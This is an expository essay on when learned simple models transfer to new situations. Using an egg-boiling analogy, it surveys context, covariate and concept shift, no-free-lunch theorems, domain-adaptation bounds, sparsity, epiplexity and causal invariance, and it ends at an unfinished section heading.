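# When learned simple models transfer between situations: the regularity conditions behind context-dependent generalisation

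## What it takes for a learned model to work somewhere new

People, animals and machines learn from a limited number of cases and then use what they learned to deal with others. Psychologists and computer scientists call it transfer when the learner uses that knowledge in a different situation from the one in which they learned it. A situation here means the circumstances in which someone learns or applies a model; machine-learning papers call it a domain or an environment. Whether transfer works depends on many things the learner may never have thought about.

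A cook at sea level boils eggs for some months and learns a rule that the yolk is soft if the egg boils for less than eight minutes and firm if it boils for longer. The cook then moves to a village at 3,000 metres, boils an egg for ten minutes and finds the yolk soft. Air pressure there is about 70 per cent of its sea-level value, so water boils at roughly 90°C instead of 100°C. A bigger flame does not help, because the extra heat only turns the water to steam faster. A yolk has to reach about 75°C to become firm, and heat flows into an egg more slowly when the temperature difference between the egg and the water is smaller. Boiling water is 25 degrees above 75°C at sea level but only about 15 degrees above it in the village, so the yolk needs several more minutes.

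The cook's rule is a simple model, meaning a learned rule that predicts an outcome from a few of the factors that influence it. Time is its one foreground factor, the input that the cook uses explicitly. Air pressure, the size of the egg and its starting temperature are background factors, which influence the outcome although the rule leaves them out. The background also includes things that merely accompany the outcome, such as the view from the kitchen window. *Context and Analogy* (Turney, 2008), which looks back on some years of work on context in machine learning, uses the same terms to describe how predictions from the foreground alone often go wrong, especially when the past background differs a lot from the future one.

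### Edmonds's account of context

*The Pragmatic Roots of Context* (Edmonds, 1999) starts from the point that anyone modelling a complex system has to settle for a partial model, because nobody can include everything. A partial model is safe if the omitted factors stay so constant that the learner can ignore them, or if the learner can recognise the circumstances in which those factors will take values that suit the model. For example, a cook who never leaves the coast can ignore altitude, while one who also cooks in the mountains can recognise when to switch to a different rule.

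On this view, a learner forms a simple model of the important features, then transfers it by recognising a later situation in which it applies and drawing conclusions from it there. Context is an abstraction of the background features that the learner recognises. For the cook, "at the coast" stands in for many such features, and the cook can use it without having heard of air pressure. The recognised features don't have to be causes. A sea view is a good sign of what the boiling point of water will be, even though it has no effect on it.

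From this, Edmonds derives two ways of studying context. A researcher can study the heuristics that a particular learner applies, such as the cues the cook goes by, or the regularity in the world that those heuristics exploit, such as the fall in pressure with height. The heuristics may not match the regularity. For example, a cook who treats snow on the ground as a sign of high altitude will overcook eggs during a snowy winter on the coast.

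In a talk called *Context as a Spurious Concept*, Graeme Hirst (1997) argued that there is no coherent theory of context in general. He held that context in conversation, which speaker and listener construct with considerable discretion, differs in kind from context in formal systems of knowledge. This objection is strong against a universal definition of context but weaker against Edmonds's, which concerns only the background to a learned model and already allows that different heuristics will produce different types of context.

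### Five conditions, and how each can fail

Spelled out as a list, the account needs all of the following to be true:

1. A few factors explain the outcome well enough for a learner to model them apart from the rest (separability).
2. The learner can tell which factors belong in the foreground and which in the background.
3. The learner can recognise a similar background when it comes round again (recognisability).
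4. The world repeats itself enough for the learner to find a model at all (regularity in learning).
5. The world goes on repeating itself enough for the model to be useful afterwards (regularity in use).

Separability holds in most kitchens, where time largely determines how an egg cooks and the salt or the make of the pan hardly matters. But if you put a dozen eggs straight from the fridge into a small pan, the water stops boiling. The effect of each minute then depends jointly on the number of eggs, the amount of water and the strength of the burner, so no rule about time alone works. There is no guarantee that a problem will separate as easily as boiling a single egg does. *Complexity and Context-Dependency* (Edmonds, 2013) starts from the principle that the universe is not arranged for our benefit and concludes that many of our models will hold only in particular contexts. Edmonds denies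 that this amounts to relativism. The egg example supports that denial, because the village and the coast need different rules but anyone can test either rule by boiling an egg there.

A simpler model does not necessarily hold more widely. *How Social Simulation Could Help Social Science Deal with Context* (Edmonds, 2020) calls the assumption that it must no more than a convenient hope, and gives the example of a linear model stripped of its variables so that only the constant remains. The result is simpler but true almost nowhere. A comparable cooking rule would be "eggs come out firm". Abstraction can still help, however. The National Academies of the United States, in a chapter on how learning transfers, report that overly contextualised knowledge can reduce transfer and that abstract representations can promote it. The two claims are compatible because whether an abstraction transfers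 depends on what it keeps. "Heat the yolk to 75°C" is more abstract than "boil it for ten minutes", and it works at any altitude because it specifies the yolk's temperature, on which setting depends.

Even when the factors that affect an outcome can be cleanly separated from those that don't, a learner may separate them wrongly. Suppose a cook at home always used the big pot to boil eggs for a long time and the small pot to boil them for a short time. Pot size then predicts how firm the yolks will be as well as boiling time does. A cook who attributes firmness to pot size will expect soft yolks in a mountain hut that has only a small pot, however long the eggs boil. Pot size is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the outcome in training only because of an accidental association.

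Leaving out a factor that matters is a harder mistake to catch. Edmonds, in an article for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, observes that we miss many background assumptions because they are part of the contexts we inhabit. A cook who has never left the coast can safely ignore air pressure when boiling eggs, because it varies too little there to affect the result. For the same reason, the cook never finds out that pressure matters. Software designers can be in the same position. *Learning and exploiting context in agents* suggests that agents, programs that act on their own, have made little use of context partly because many of them work in a single context, which stays implicit in their design.

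Recognisability fails when the cook arrives by night train, sees no sign of the altitude and confidently uses the sea-level rule, which is still correct at sea level. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert stress in *Contextual inference in learning and memory* that learners rarely observe a context directly and have to infer it. The influences they list on this inference include feedback on performance, sensory cues unrelated to performance, and spontaneous factors such as the passage of time. A runny yolk is performance feedback, while a road sign giving the altitude is a sensory cue that the cook can use before boiling an egg.

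Feedback can show that a model has failed without showing why. A runny yolk could mean that the cook is in the wrong context for the rule, or that the rule itself was never right. In *Learning Appropriate Contexts*, which also sets out an algorithm for learning where each model applies, Edmonds argues that nobody can settle this by looking at one model in isolation. The remedy is to check the other models in the same context. If the potatoes and the rice are also underdone, the cook has probably misjudged the context. If they are fine, the egg rule is more likely at fault, perhaps because these are goose eggs.

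People are often good at this sort of recognition. When a lecture ends and someone brings out wine, everybody in the room starts to behave differently. Edmonds points out that contexts shared across a society acquire their own names, clothes and spaces, which make them even easier to recognise. The separate high-altitude directions on some cake mixes help cooks in the same way. In *Integrating Learning and Inference in Multi-Agent Systems Using Cognitive Context*, Edmonds and Norling (2007) propose that an agent should identify its context by an imprecise learning process and reason with crisp models inside each context. The cook, for example, can apply an exact rule, such as adding four minutes, with only a vague sense of being "up in the mountains".

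Learning a model requires some regularity. Weather changes the air pressure at sea level by a few per cent, which shifts the boiling point of water by a degree or so, and the cook's notes on boiling eggs from Monday still agree with those from Friday. If the pressure instead changed by a third from one day to the next, for no reason the cook could detect, the notes would contradict one another, and boiling more eggs would reveal only an average cooking time. The no-free-lunch theorems state a general form of this problem mathematically.

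There can be enough regularity for a learner to find a model but too little for it to use the model again. Suppose a cook on a long trek spends a week at each camp, and every camp is at a new height. The pressure is steady within a week, so a few breakfasts are enough to work out the right cooking time for that camp, but the rule doesn't work at the next one. The cook could reuse rules if the camps fell into groups, say a dozen near the coast and a dozen near 3,000 metres, by keeping one rule for each group and learning to tell which group a camp belongs to. In Edmonds's account, contexts depend on this kind of clustering. They exist where the conditions under which different models apply cluster closely enough to be worth treating as a unit, which depends on the problem and on the learner's resources and limitations.

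### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two ways a new situation can differ from the old one. In covariate shift, some inputs (statisticians call them covariates) become more or less common, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose the cook, still at sea level, boils 100 eggs for a family that likes them soft and then 100 for a café whose customers prefer them between soft and hard.

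| Boiling time | Eggs for the family | Eggs for the café | Firm yolks, in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 80 | 10 | 0% |
| 7 minutes | 10 | 80 | 40% |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The eight-minute rule gives the wrong prediction for 4 of the family's eggs and for 32 of the café's. Boiling works the same way in both places, and the rule is still the best possible from time alone. But most of the café's eggs boil for seven minutes, and at that time the result depends on the egg's size and starting temperature, which the rule leaves out. The cook could also have learned a worse rule at home, after seeing only ten seven-minute eggs. There is about one chance in six that six or more of those ten would have come out firm. A cook who concluded from this that seven minutes gives a firm yolk would be wrong about 48 of the café's eggs.

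Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome. Here the cook boils the same 100 eggs for the same times at sea level and in the village.

| Boiling time | Eggs in each place | Firm yolks at sea level | Firm yolks at 3,000 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 minutes | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 100% | 40% |

The rule is wrong about 4 eggs at sea level and 49 in the village. More practice at the coast would have corrected the mistake about seven-minute eggs in the café, but it doesn't correct the village errors, because every further egg at sea level confirms a relation that does not hold in the village.

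Which of the two names fits depends on what the model takes as input. If the cook makes air pressure a second foreground factor, the move uphill becomes a covariate shift: the relation between time, pressure and firmness is the same at every height, and only the pressures that occur are different. With pressure left in the background, the same move is a concept shift. The laws of probability make the link exact. In any one situation,

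P(firm | time) = Σ P(firm | time, pressure) × P(pressure | time)

where the upright bar means "given" and the sum runs over all the pressures that occur. The first term on the right comes from the physics of eggs and is an invariant relation, the same in every situation considered (so long as the eggs themselves are of the same sort). The second term gives the mix of pressures that goes with each boiling time, and it changes when the cook climbs. The left-hand side is what the cook learned from experience, and it changes too, unless firmness hardly depends on pressure. Edmonds's two safe cases both appear in this line. Constant pressure holds the second term still, and a cook who can recognise the altitude can keep a separate left-hand side for each place.

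The cook should not simply move every factor into the foreground, because an invariant relation helps only a learner who has some way to find it. Sea-level notes contain no low pressures, so a cook who had only those notes would have to guess how the relation continues there.

Now suppose the cook works in both kitchens but keeps a single notebook and doesn't record which kitchen each egg came from. If each kitchen supplies half of the ten-minute eggs, 70 per cent of those in the notebook will be firm, which is true of neither kitchen. Edmonds describes a worse case, in which a data set mixes two kinds of situation, A and B. In A, raising a variable *a* is strongly associated with more of an outcome *x*, and raising *b* is weakly associated with less of an outcome *y*. In B, raising *a* is weakly associated with less *x*, and raising *b* is strongly associated with more *y*. If A is twice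 as common as B, one model fitted to all the data might show a weak positive link between *a* and *x* and no link between *b* and *y*. A policymaker who wants more of both outcomes would then raise only *a*, and would push *x* the wrong way in a third of the cases. Adding a variable that marks the kind of situation does not help unless it can switch whole parts of the model on and off.

The example is invented, so it shows only that pooling can mislead in this way. Edmonds adds that pooling over many kinds of situation should produce a large number of significant correlations that together explain little of the variation, and that social scientists often find this. They do, but ordinary noise and unmeasured causes would produce much the same pattern.

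### What proofs, experiments and records can establish

A physicist can prove from the equation for heat flow that an egg takes longer to reach 75°C in cooler water. The proof holds whenever its assumptions do, but it can't show whether they hold in a particular kitchen. An experimenter can put identical eggs in identical pans inside two pressure chambers and lower the pressure in one of them. If only the yolks in that chamber stay soft, pressure is the cause. But the experimenter chose the pressures and kept everything else equal, so the result doesn't show how often pressure is what spoils breakfast in real kitchens. To find that out, someone would have to read the complaints book at the village inn, which records real eggs served to real guests. But the inn also has an old stove, a different supplier of eggs and a cook who has just arrived from the coast, and nobody can tell from the book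 alone whether pressure or one of these made the yolks run.

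## Theorems on what regularity learning requires

Theorists have proved that learning is impossible when results follow no pattern, and have worked out how much pattern is enough for learning.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a cook records three yes-or-no facts about each egg: whether it boiled for more than eight minutes, whether it is large, and whether it came straight from the fridge. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, there are eight kinds of egg, from 000 to 111. Assume that eggs of the same kind always turn out alike. A list that marks each kind as soft or firm then predicts how every egg turns out, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible lists.

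The cook has tried five kinds. Eggs 000, 001 and 010 came out soft, and eggs 100 and 101 came out firm. The natural guess is that a long boil makes a yolk firm and nothing else matters, so 011 will be soft, and 110 and 111 will be firm. A contrary cook looks at the same five eggs and predicts the opposite for all three. Eight of the 256 lists agree with the five eggs, one for each way of filling in the kinds that nobody has tried:

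| 011 | 110 | 111 | Cook's correct predictions | Contrary cook's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | soft | soft | 1 | 2 |
| soft | soft | firm | 2 | 1 |
| soft | firm | soft | 2 | 1 |
| soft | firm | firm | 3 | 0 |
| firm | soft | soft | 0 | 3 |
| firm | soft | firm | 1 | 2 |
| firm | firm | soft | 1 | 2 |
| firm | firm | firm | 2 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 12, so each cook averages 1.5 correct predictions out of three, the same as tossing a coin would give. Any other set of predictions has the same average, whatever the results of the first five eggs, because each untried kind is soft in half of the lists and firm in the other half.

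Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result now called the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, for any two learning methods A and B, there are as many possible truths under which A makes fewer errors than B as there are under which B makes fewer than A. Wolpert counts only errors on inputs missing from the training data, since a learner can get the others right from memory. The theorem applies even to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. Averaged over all possible truths, this works no better than keeping the one that does worst.

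If the cook knows beforehand that firmness depends on at most one of the three facts, only eight lists are left: always soft, always firm, and two for each fact (firm when the answer is yes, or firm when it is no). Any two of these lists agree on at most four of the eight kinds of egg, so they can't both match the same five results. The results for any five kinds therefore identify the true list, and the cook gets the other three right. Three well-chosen kinds, such as 100, 010 and 001, would be enough, because each list gives a different combination of results for them.

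The five eggs are the same in both versions of the story. The difference comes from knowing that at most one fact matters, which is an extreme form of separability. The cook could not have learned this from the five eggs, because seven of the eight lists in the table break the one-fact rule and still fit everything the cook has seen.

Wolpert took the result to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, though not that they do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object to the averaging. Giving all 256 lists equal weight amounts to assuming that each untried egg is a coin toss whatever the others did, and nobody can learn anything under that assumption. Wolpert had argued that anyone who prefers unequal weights must justify them, and that the methods are again equal when averaged over all possible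 weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average just repeats the same assumption about the weightings, and that the burden was on Wolpert to justify the equal weights.

A weaker result, which needs no weights, is that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods also use a set of candidate rules supplied by the user. Learning theorists can prove that such a method will do about as well as any rule in that set. A cook who supplies the eight one-fact lists gets this kind of guarantee, but has to find out some other way whether the true list is one of the eight, because that depends on facts about eggs.

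### Whether real problems are regular

A common reply to the theorem is that real problems look nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. A very short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones. For a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself, since at most about two strings in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A labelling drawn at random from all possible labellings is therefore nearly always incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues prove that on a large set of such labels, no classifier can do noticeably better than chance unless its own description is long enough to store many of the answers.

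The team trained neural networks on tables of data and on standard image collections, then used the networks to encode the correct labels. They counted the bits needed for the network, the corrections to its predictions and the decoding program. For most of the data sets, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels, so the labels were almost certainly not random.

The networks also favoured simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on, for example, advertising clicks and airline delays into small images, and gave them to a type of network designed for photographs. It predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas. Untrained versions of the earlier GPT-2, with random weights, also produced simple sequences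 far more often than complicated ones, so GPT-3's preference may not come only from its training text.

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) look to physics for the answer. A greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 shades can take 256^1,000,000 forms, and an arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate entry for each. Describing physical processes usually takes far fewer numbers. For example, a microphone might record air pressure at 1,000 successive moments. A formula for the logarithm of the probability of each possible recording has 501,501 adjustable numbers if it multiplies at most two readings together. If only neighbouring readings interact, about 2,000 remain, and if the same relation also holds at every moment, there are just three. *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a 2025 thesis, continues this approach and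 singles out locality and compositionality (building complex things from simpler parts) as key principles for deep learning.

This argument is weakest for models that leave out variables, as every simple model does. The cook's rule, for example, leaves out air pressure. Lin and colleagues themselves warn that discarding some of the variables in a simple system generally leaves something complicated. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), a review of theory on deep networks, adds that whether a problem is simple depends on the question as well as the input. Whether a photograph has an even number of black pixels is a clear question, but knowing only some of the pixels doesn't help to answer it. The review proposes instead that methods built on local structure are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution.

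Both replies explain well why learning has worked so far. The data are compressible, physics gives a reason why they should be, and neural networks favour the same sort of simplicity. But the replies are circular as arguments that learning will continue to work, because the data sets all come from the past and physicists also learned their laws from past observations. David Hume raised this problem about all reasoning from experience in the eighteenth century. The data sets are also a biased sample, since researchers rarely publish and reuse one on which no method beats chance.

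Sterkenburg and Grünwald would say that a learner needs only a defensible set of candidate rules for the problem at hand, not a guarantee about the world at large. That seems right for the cook, who has decent reasons to think that only a few things affect a yolk. But it leaves open whether a rule learned in one kitchen will work in another. The results from the coast and those from the village may each be highly compressible without the same short program fitting both.

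### Limits on the error in a new situation

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a learner who has a rule from one situation, the source, and wants to use it in another, the target. The learner can see inputs from the target but not yet the outcomes. For every rule h in a chosen set H, they prove that

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½D + λ

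D measures how different the source and target inputs are. The term ½D is the largest gap, across all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a target case, either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the rules disagree in the target. That rate is at most ½D higher than in the source. In the source, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate no greater than the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the source and target errors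 of h* sum to λ.

The egg examples of covariate shift and concept shift show how the terms behave. Let H contain every rule of the form "firm if boiled for more than t minutes", and let h be the rule with t = 8.

| Move | Source error | ½D | λ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the family to the café | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| From sea level to the village | 0.04 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

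In the café, ½D is large because a six-minute rule and an eight-minute rule disagree only about seven-minute eggs, which make up 10 per cent of the family's eggs and 80 per cent of the café's. The bound exceeds 1, which makes it useless here because no error rate can be higher than 1. In the village, the boiling times are the same as at sea level, so D is zero, but λ is large because no rule about time alone works well in both places.

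A learner can estimate D without seeing any outcomes, by training a classifier to predict which situation each input came from. If the best such classifier does little better than chance, D is small. The learner cannot estimate λ this way, because λ depends on the outcomes in the target. A cook who has just arrived in the village can check that the inn boils its eggs for the usual times, but cannot tell from those times that λ is 0.53. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expect λ to be small in many practical problems. Their example is a spam filter moved from one person's email to another's, where the messages differ but people mostly agree on what counts as spam.

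Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a learner cannot do without λ just by assuming that any change is a covariate shift, even when the inputs in the two situations are very similar. In a version of their example with eggs, an egg comes out soft if it boils for an odd number of seconds and firm if it boils for an even number. One kitchen uses only odd numbers and the other only even ones. The relation between time and firmness is the same in both, and any range of boiling times covers almost the same share of eggs in each, so D is close to zero. But a cook who learns in the odd kitchen that every egg comes out soft will be wrong about every egg in the even kitchen.

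A better learning method would not help this cook. The odd-second results fit both a world in which even-second eggs are firm and one in which they are soft, so any prediction that is right in one world is wrong in the other. This is the no-free-lunch argument again, applied to a case where the same unchanging law holds in both kitchens. Real cooks can generalise from one boiling time to the next because eggs boiled a second apart turn out much the same. The construction also needs a very large number of possible inputs, as there are with photographs or sentences. The three boiling times used by the family and the café are too few.

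Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either, if the inputs differ a lot. A popular remedy is reweighting, which gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the target. For example, a cook preparing for the café might count each of the family's seven-minute eggs eight times. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, because both provide the same labelled source examples and the same unlabelled target inputs. In one task, reweighting turns a rule that is wrong about every target case into one that is right about nearly all of them, and in the other it does the reverse. A small D and a small λ are sufficient together, and adding covariate shift does not strengthen the guarantee.

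### Rules that use few features

The kitchen of odd and even seconds resembles a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. Assuming that the future will resemble the past does not help us choose between them, because both predictions continue a pattern from the past.

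Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, suggest preferring rules that use as few features as possible, where a feature is a single recorded property. "Green" uses only colour, while "grue" uses colour and date. The paper gives a parallel example from machine learning, a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Suppose one background pixel is dark in every training photograph. The rule "cat XOR pixel", where XOR means "one or the other but not both", gives the right answer when the pixel is dark and the opposite answer when it is bright. It therefore fits the training photographs perfectly but gets every animal wrong in photographs where the pixel is bright.

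Their theorem concerns a learner with n features to choose from and a true rule f that uses at most k of them. The learner picks any rule h that also uses at most k features and fits all the training examples. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, the number of examples needed is of order

(d + k log n) / ε

Here ε is the acceptable error rate, and d measures how flexible the rules are once the learner has chosen k features. Specifically, d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. With that many examples, h will very probably have an error rate of at most ε in the new situation, provided that the features used by f or h occur there in the same combinations and with the same frequencies as in training. The other features can change in any way.

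The term k log n comes from counting the ways to choose k features, of which there are at most n^k. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). To make it unlikely that a bad rule fits the examples for any choice of features, e^(−εm) has to be smaller than 1/n^k, so m must be larger than (k log n)/ε. For rules with five features, k log n doubles from about 35 to 69 when n rises from a thousand to a million. Since d stays the same, the number of examples required less than doubles.

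The match has to include the features of the learned rule as well as those of the true one, because an error is a case in which h and f give different answers, and that depends on the features of both. The cook who attributes firmness to pot size boils half the eggs at home for ten minutes in the big pot and the other half for four minutes in the small one. In a new kitchen, half the eggs still boil for ten minutes and half are still in the big pot, but someone chooses the pots at random. The combinations of boiling time and pot size have changed, so the cook's rule is wrong about half the eggs.

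The learner can check whether the features h uses have changed, but to check the features of the true rule, f, it would have to know f. Aaronson and colleagues show that the learner can choose h without knowing f, because the guarantee covers every rule that fits. But the range of new situations the guarantee covers depends on which rule is true, so the learner cannot tell exactly which situations it includes.

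An approximate match is also enough, but it requires more examples. Let r be the lowest ratio of training frequency to new-situation frequency among all events that happen at least a fraction ε of the time in the new situation. The number of examples needed then grows by a factor of roughly 1/r. Seven-minute eggs are eight times as common in the café as at home, so r is 1/8 and the cook needs about eight times as many eggs. More varied training data can raise r, which is one theoretical reason to expect data diversity to help. In the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, by contrast, ½D stays at 0.70 however many eggs the family eats.

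This advantage requires a rule without exceptions. Where there is none, Aaronson and colleagues bound the error by (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error that any allowed rule achieves and λ is again the best joint error. This bound applies to the eggs, because seven-minute eggs are sometimes firm and sometimes soft. For the café, (0.04 + 0.36) divided by 1/8 gives 3.2, which is even less useful than 1.10. For the village, r is 1 and the result is 0.57, as before. Using few features does not protect the cook against a change in the relation itself.

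The paper includes a test that uses 2024 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers trained models on 81,451 people in California and tested them on 58,797 in Texas. The data had 711 columns, and the researchers varied a penalty that discourages using many of them, which produced models that used between 8 and about 700. With about 100 columns, accuracy (averaged over the two income groups) was 87.5 per cent on Californians held back from training and 86.8 per cent on Texans. With about 700 columns, it was only 77.3 per cent on Texans but 87.6 per cent on the Californians, so testing only in California would not have revealed the harm from the extra columns.

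This is at most suggestive evidence for the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues compared the columns between the states one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns combinations, and they could not know which features the true rule uses. They also set the categories that appear only in the Californian data to zero for every Texan. Some of the drop may therefore come from large models relying on columns that are all zero in the Texan data.

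Goodman argued that "grue" is more complicated than "green" only if we start with words like "green" and "blue". He defined "bleen" as blue if someone examines the object before the date and green otherwise. For a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs two features, because it means grue before the date and bleen after it. Counting features therefore favours "green" only if colour is already a feature. Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience comes already divided into features, such as what we see and what we hear.

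They also offer a version of the theorem that depends less on this assumption, in which the rule uses k weighted sums of the features instead of k features. Suppose a cook records an egg's boiling time plus its weight, and its boiling time minus its weight, instead of recording the two separately. A rule about time now needs both records, but time is still a single weighted sum, half of one record plus half of the other, so the rule counts as equally simple either way. The objection about arbitrariness therefore doesn't apply when the new features are weighted sums of the old ones.

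However, the number of examples needed now grows in proportion to n instead of log n, so going from a thousand features to a million multiplies it by up to a thousand. Aaronson and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable, even for rules that check only whether one weighted sum is positive. They also have to restrict how the rule uses the sums. If it may depend on whether the whole-number part of a sum is odd, some choice of weights will fit any labels on any number of points, so the learner learns nothing from finding weights that fit. They therefore allow only rules built from a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, which still cover many common neural networks.

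Weighted sums do not solve the problem of "grue", however. Score an object 1 for being green and 0 for being blue, and add 1 if nobody examines it before the date. It is grue exactly when the total is 1. "Grue" therefore depends on a single weighted sum, just as "green" does, and the number of sums gives no reason to prefer either. Which of them is simpler by number of cut-offs depends on the features we start from. "Green" needs one cut-off and "grue" needs two if we start from "green" and the date, but the reverse holds if we start from "grue" and the date. A prior view of which features are natural must therefore come from outside the theorem, as must the assumption that the relation stays the same, for which theories of causation offer reasons.

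### Learners with limited time

The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues covers how many examples a learner needs, but not how much computation it takes to find a rule that fits them. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five features from a thousand, and about a quadrillion times as many to choose five from a million. A learner that tries every combination will run out of time long before it runs out of data. The paper lists finding explicit algorithms among its open problems.

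Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the time limit into their measure of what there is to learn. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and pick the one that minimises the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of that program is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The remaining bits look random to such a learner.

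Epiplexity differs most sharply from Kolmogorov complexity on the output of pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses. If a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the string's Kolmogorov complexity is low, because the generator and the seed together describe it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for learners whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the length of the data, nearly all the bits of such a string count as random and the epiplexity is close to a small constant. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that such generators exist. So showing that real data are compressible, as Goldblum and colleagues did, does not by itself show that anyone can learn from them. Their case rests more on having compressed the data with trained networks, which had evidently learned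 the pattern.

A learner with limited time can also have more to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules determine which squares of a grid are on or off at each step. An observer with unlimited time could predict every square by applying the rules. An observer with less time does better to learn how certain shapes, such as "gliders", regularly travel across the grid, and to use them to make predictions. A model of gliders is simple in the same sense as the cook's rule, because it tracks a few shapes and leaves out the individual squares. This fits Edmonds's view that the contexts worth recognising depend on the learner's resources.

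Finzi and colleagues estimate the epiplexity of real data by training a neural network on it. A rough measure is the area between the network's prediction error curve during training and that curve's final level. They report that data with higher epiplexity tend to produce models that generalise more broadly, and they use this to help explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. They stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on a particular new task, because it measures how much structure a model has absorbed, not whether the task requires that structure.

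## Theorems on causes that stay the same across situations

The error bounds of Ben-David and colleagues and of Aaronson and colleagues do not explain why the relation between inputs and outcome should stay the same in a new situation. Theorists of causation answer that some mechanisms, such as the flow of heat into an egg, keep working the same way when other things change. A model that captures such a mechanism should then transfer, while one that captures only an association may not.

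### Mechanisms that change separately

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, state this idea as the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the process that produces one variable from its direct causes, and they describe it by the probability of each value of the variable given those causes. Changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, a cook who knows how heat flows into eggs has learned nothing about how customers like their eggs. The variables can still be closely related. Customers' tastes set the boiling time, which largely determines firmness, but they have no effect on how heat flows into the eggs.

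Schölkopf and colleagues use this principle to derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, the idea that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only some of the mechanisms. For example, when the cook moved from the family to the café, the physics stayed the same while the customers' tastes changed.

| | Family | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-minute eggs that are firm | 40% | 40% |
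| Ten-minute eggs that are firm | 100% | 100% |
| All eggs that are firm | 14% | 42% |
| Firm eggs that boiled for ten minutes | 71% | 24% |

Someone who predicts yolk firmness from boiling time has to relearn only how often each time occurs, while someone who works backwards has to relearn both how often yolks are firm and how long a firm egg must have boiled. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar example with weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, but the effect of altitude on temperature should be nearly the same in both countries.

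This difference can also reveal which way causation runs. The method in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) counts how many of the probabilities implied by each candidate causal diagram change between situations. For the eggs, the count is one if time causes firmness and two if firmness causes time, so the method correctly picks the first diagram, which has fewer changes. Causal models are useful in practice because a learner that has one needs to adapt only the parts that changed (*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, 2024).

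However, the learner may need the part that changed. The move to the village was also a sparse shift, but the cook's rule failed there because it left out air pressure. Sparsity is also a hypothesis, not a theorem. For example, a cook who leaves home for a factory kitchen gets new eggs, pans, burners and customers all at once.

The economist Herbert Simon described a related property, near-decomposability, in 1962. A system is nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. Simon's example is a well-insulated building with fairly good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions inside each room. Temperatures even out within a room in hours but take days to even out across the building. Over a few hours, one can therefore predict the temperatures in a room while ignoring the other rooms. Over several days the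 other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

Near-decomposability is thus a form of separability, and it explains why a learner can leave most factors out of a model. Independent mechanisms explain why the relations that remain might still hold in a new situation. A system can have one property without the other. For example, a burner and a pan of water interact strongly, yet replacing the burner does not change how hot water heats an egg. Schölkopf and colleagues trace their hypothesis of independent mechanisms to another of Simon's ideas, that the true causal structure is the one that stays the same when background conditions change.

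### Carrying an effect to another population

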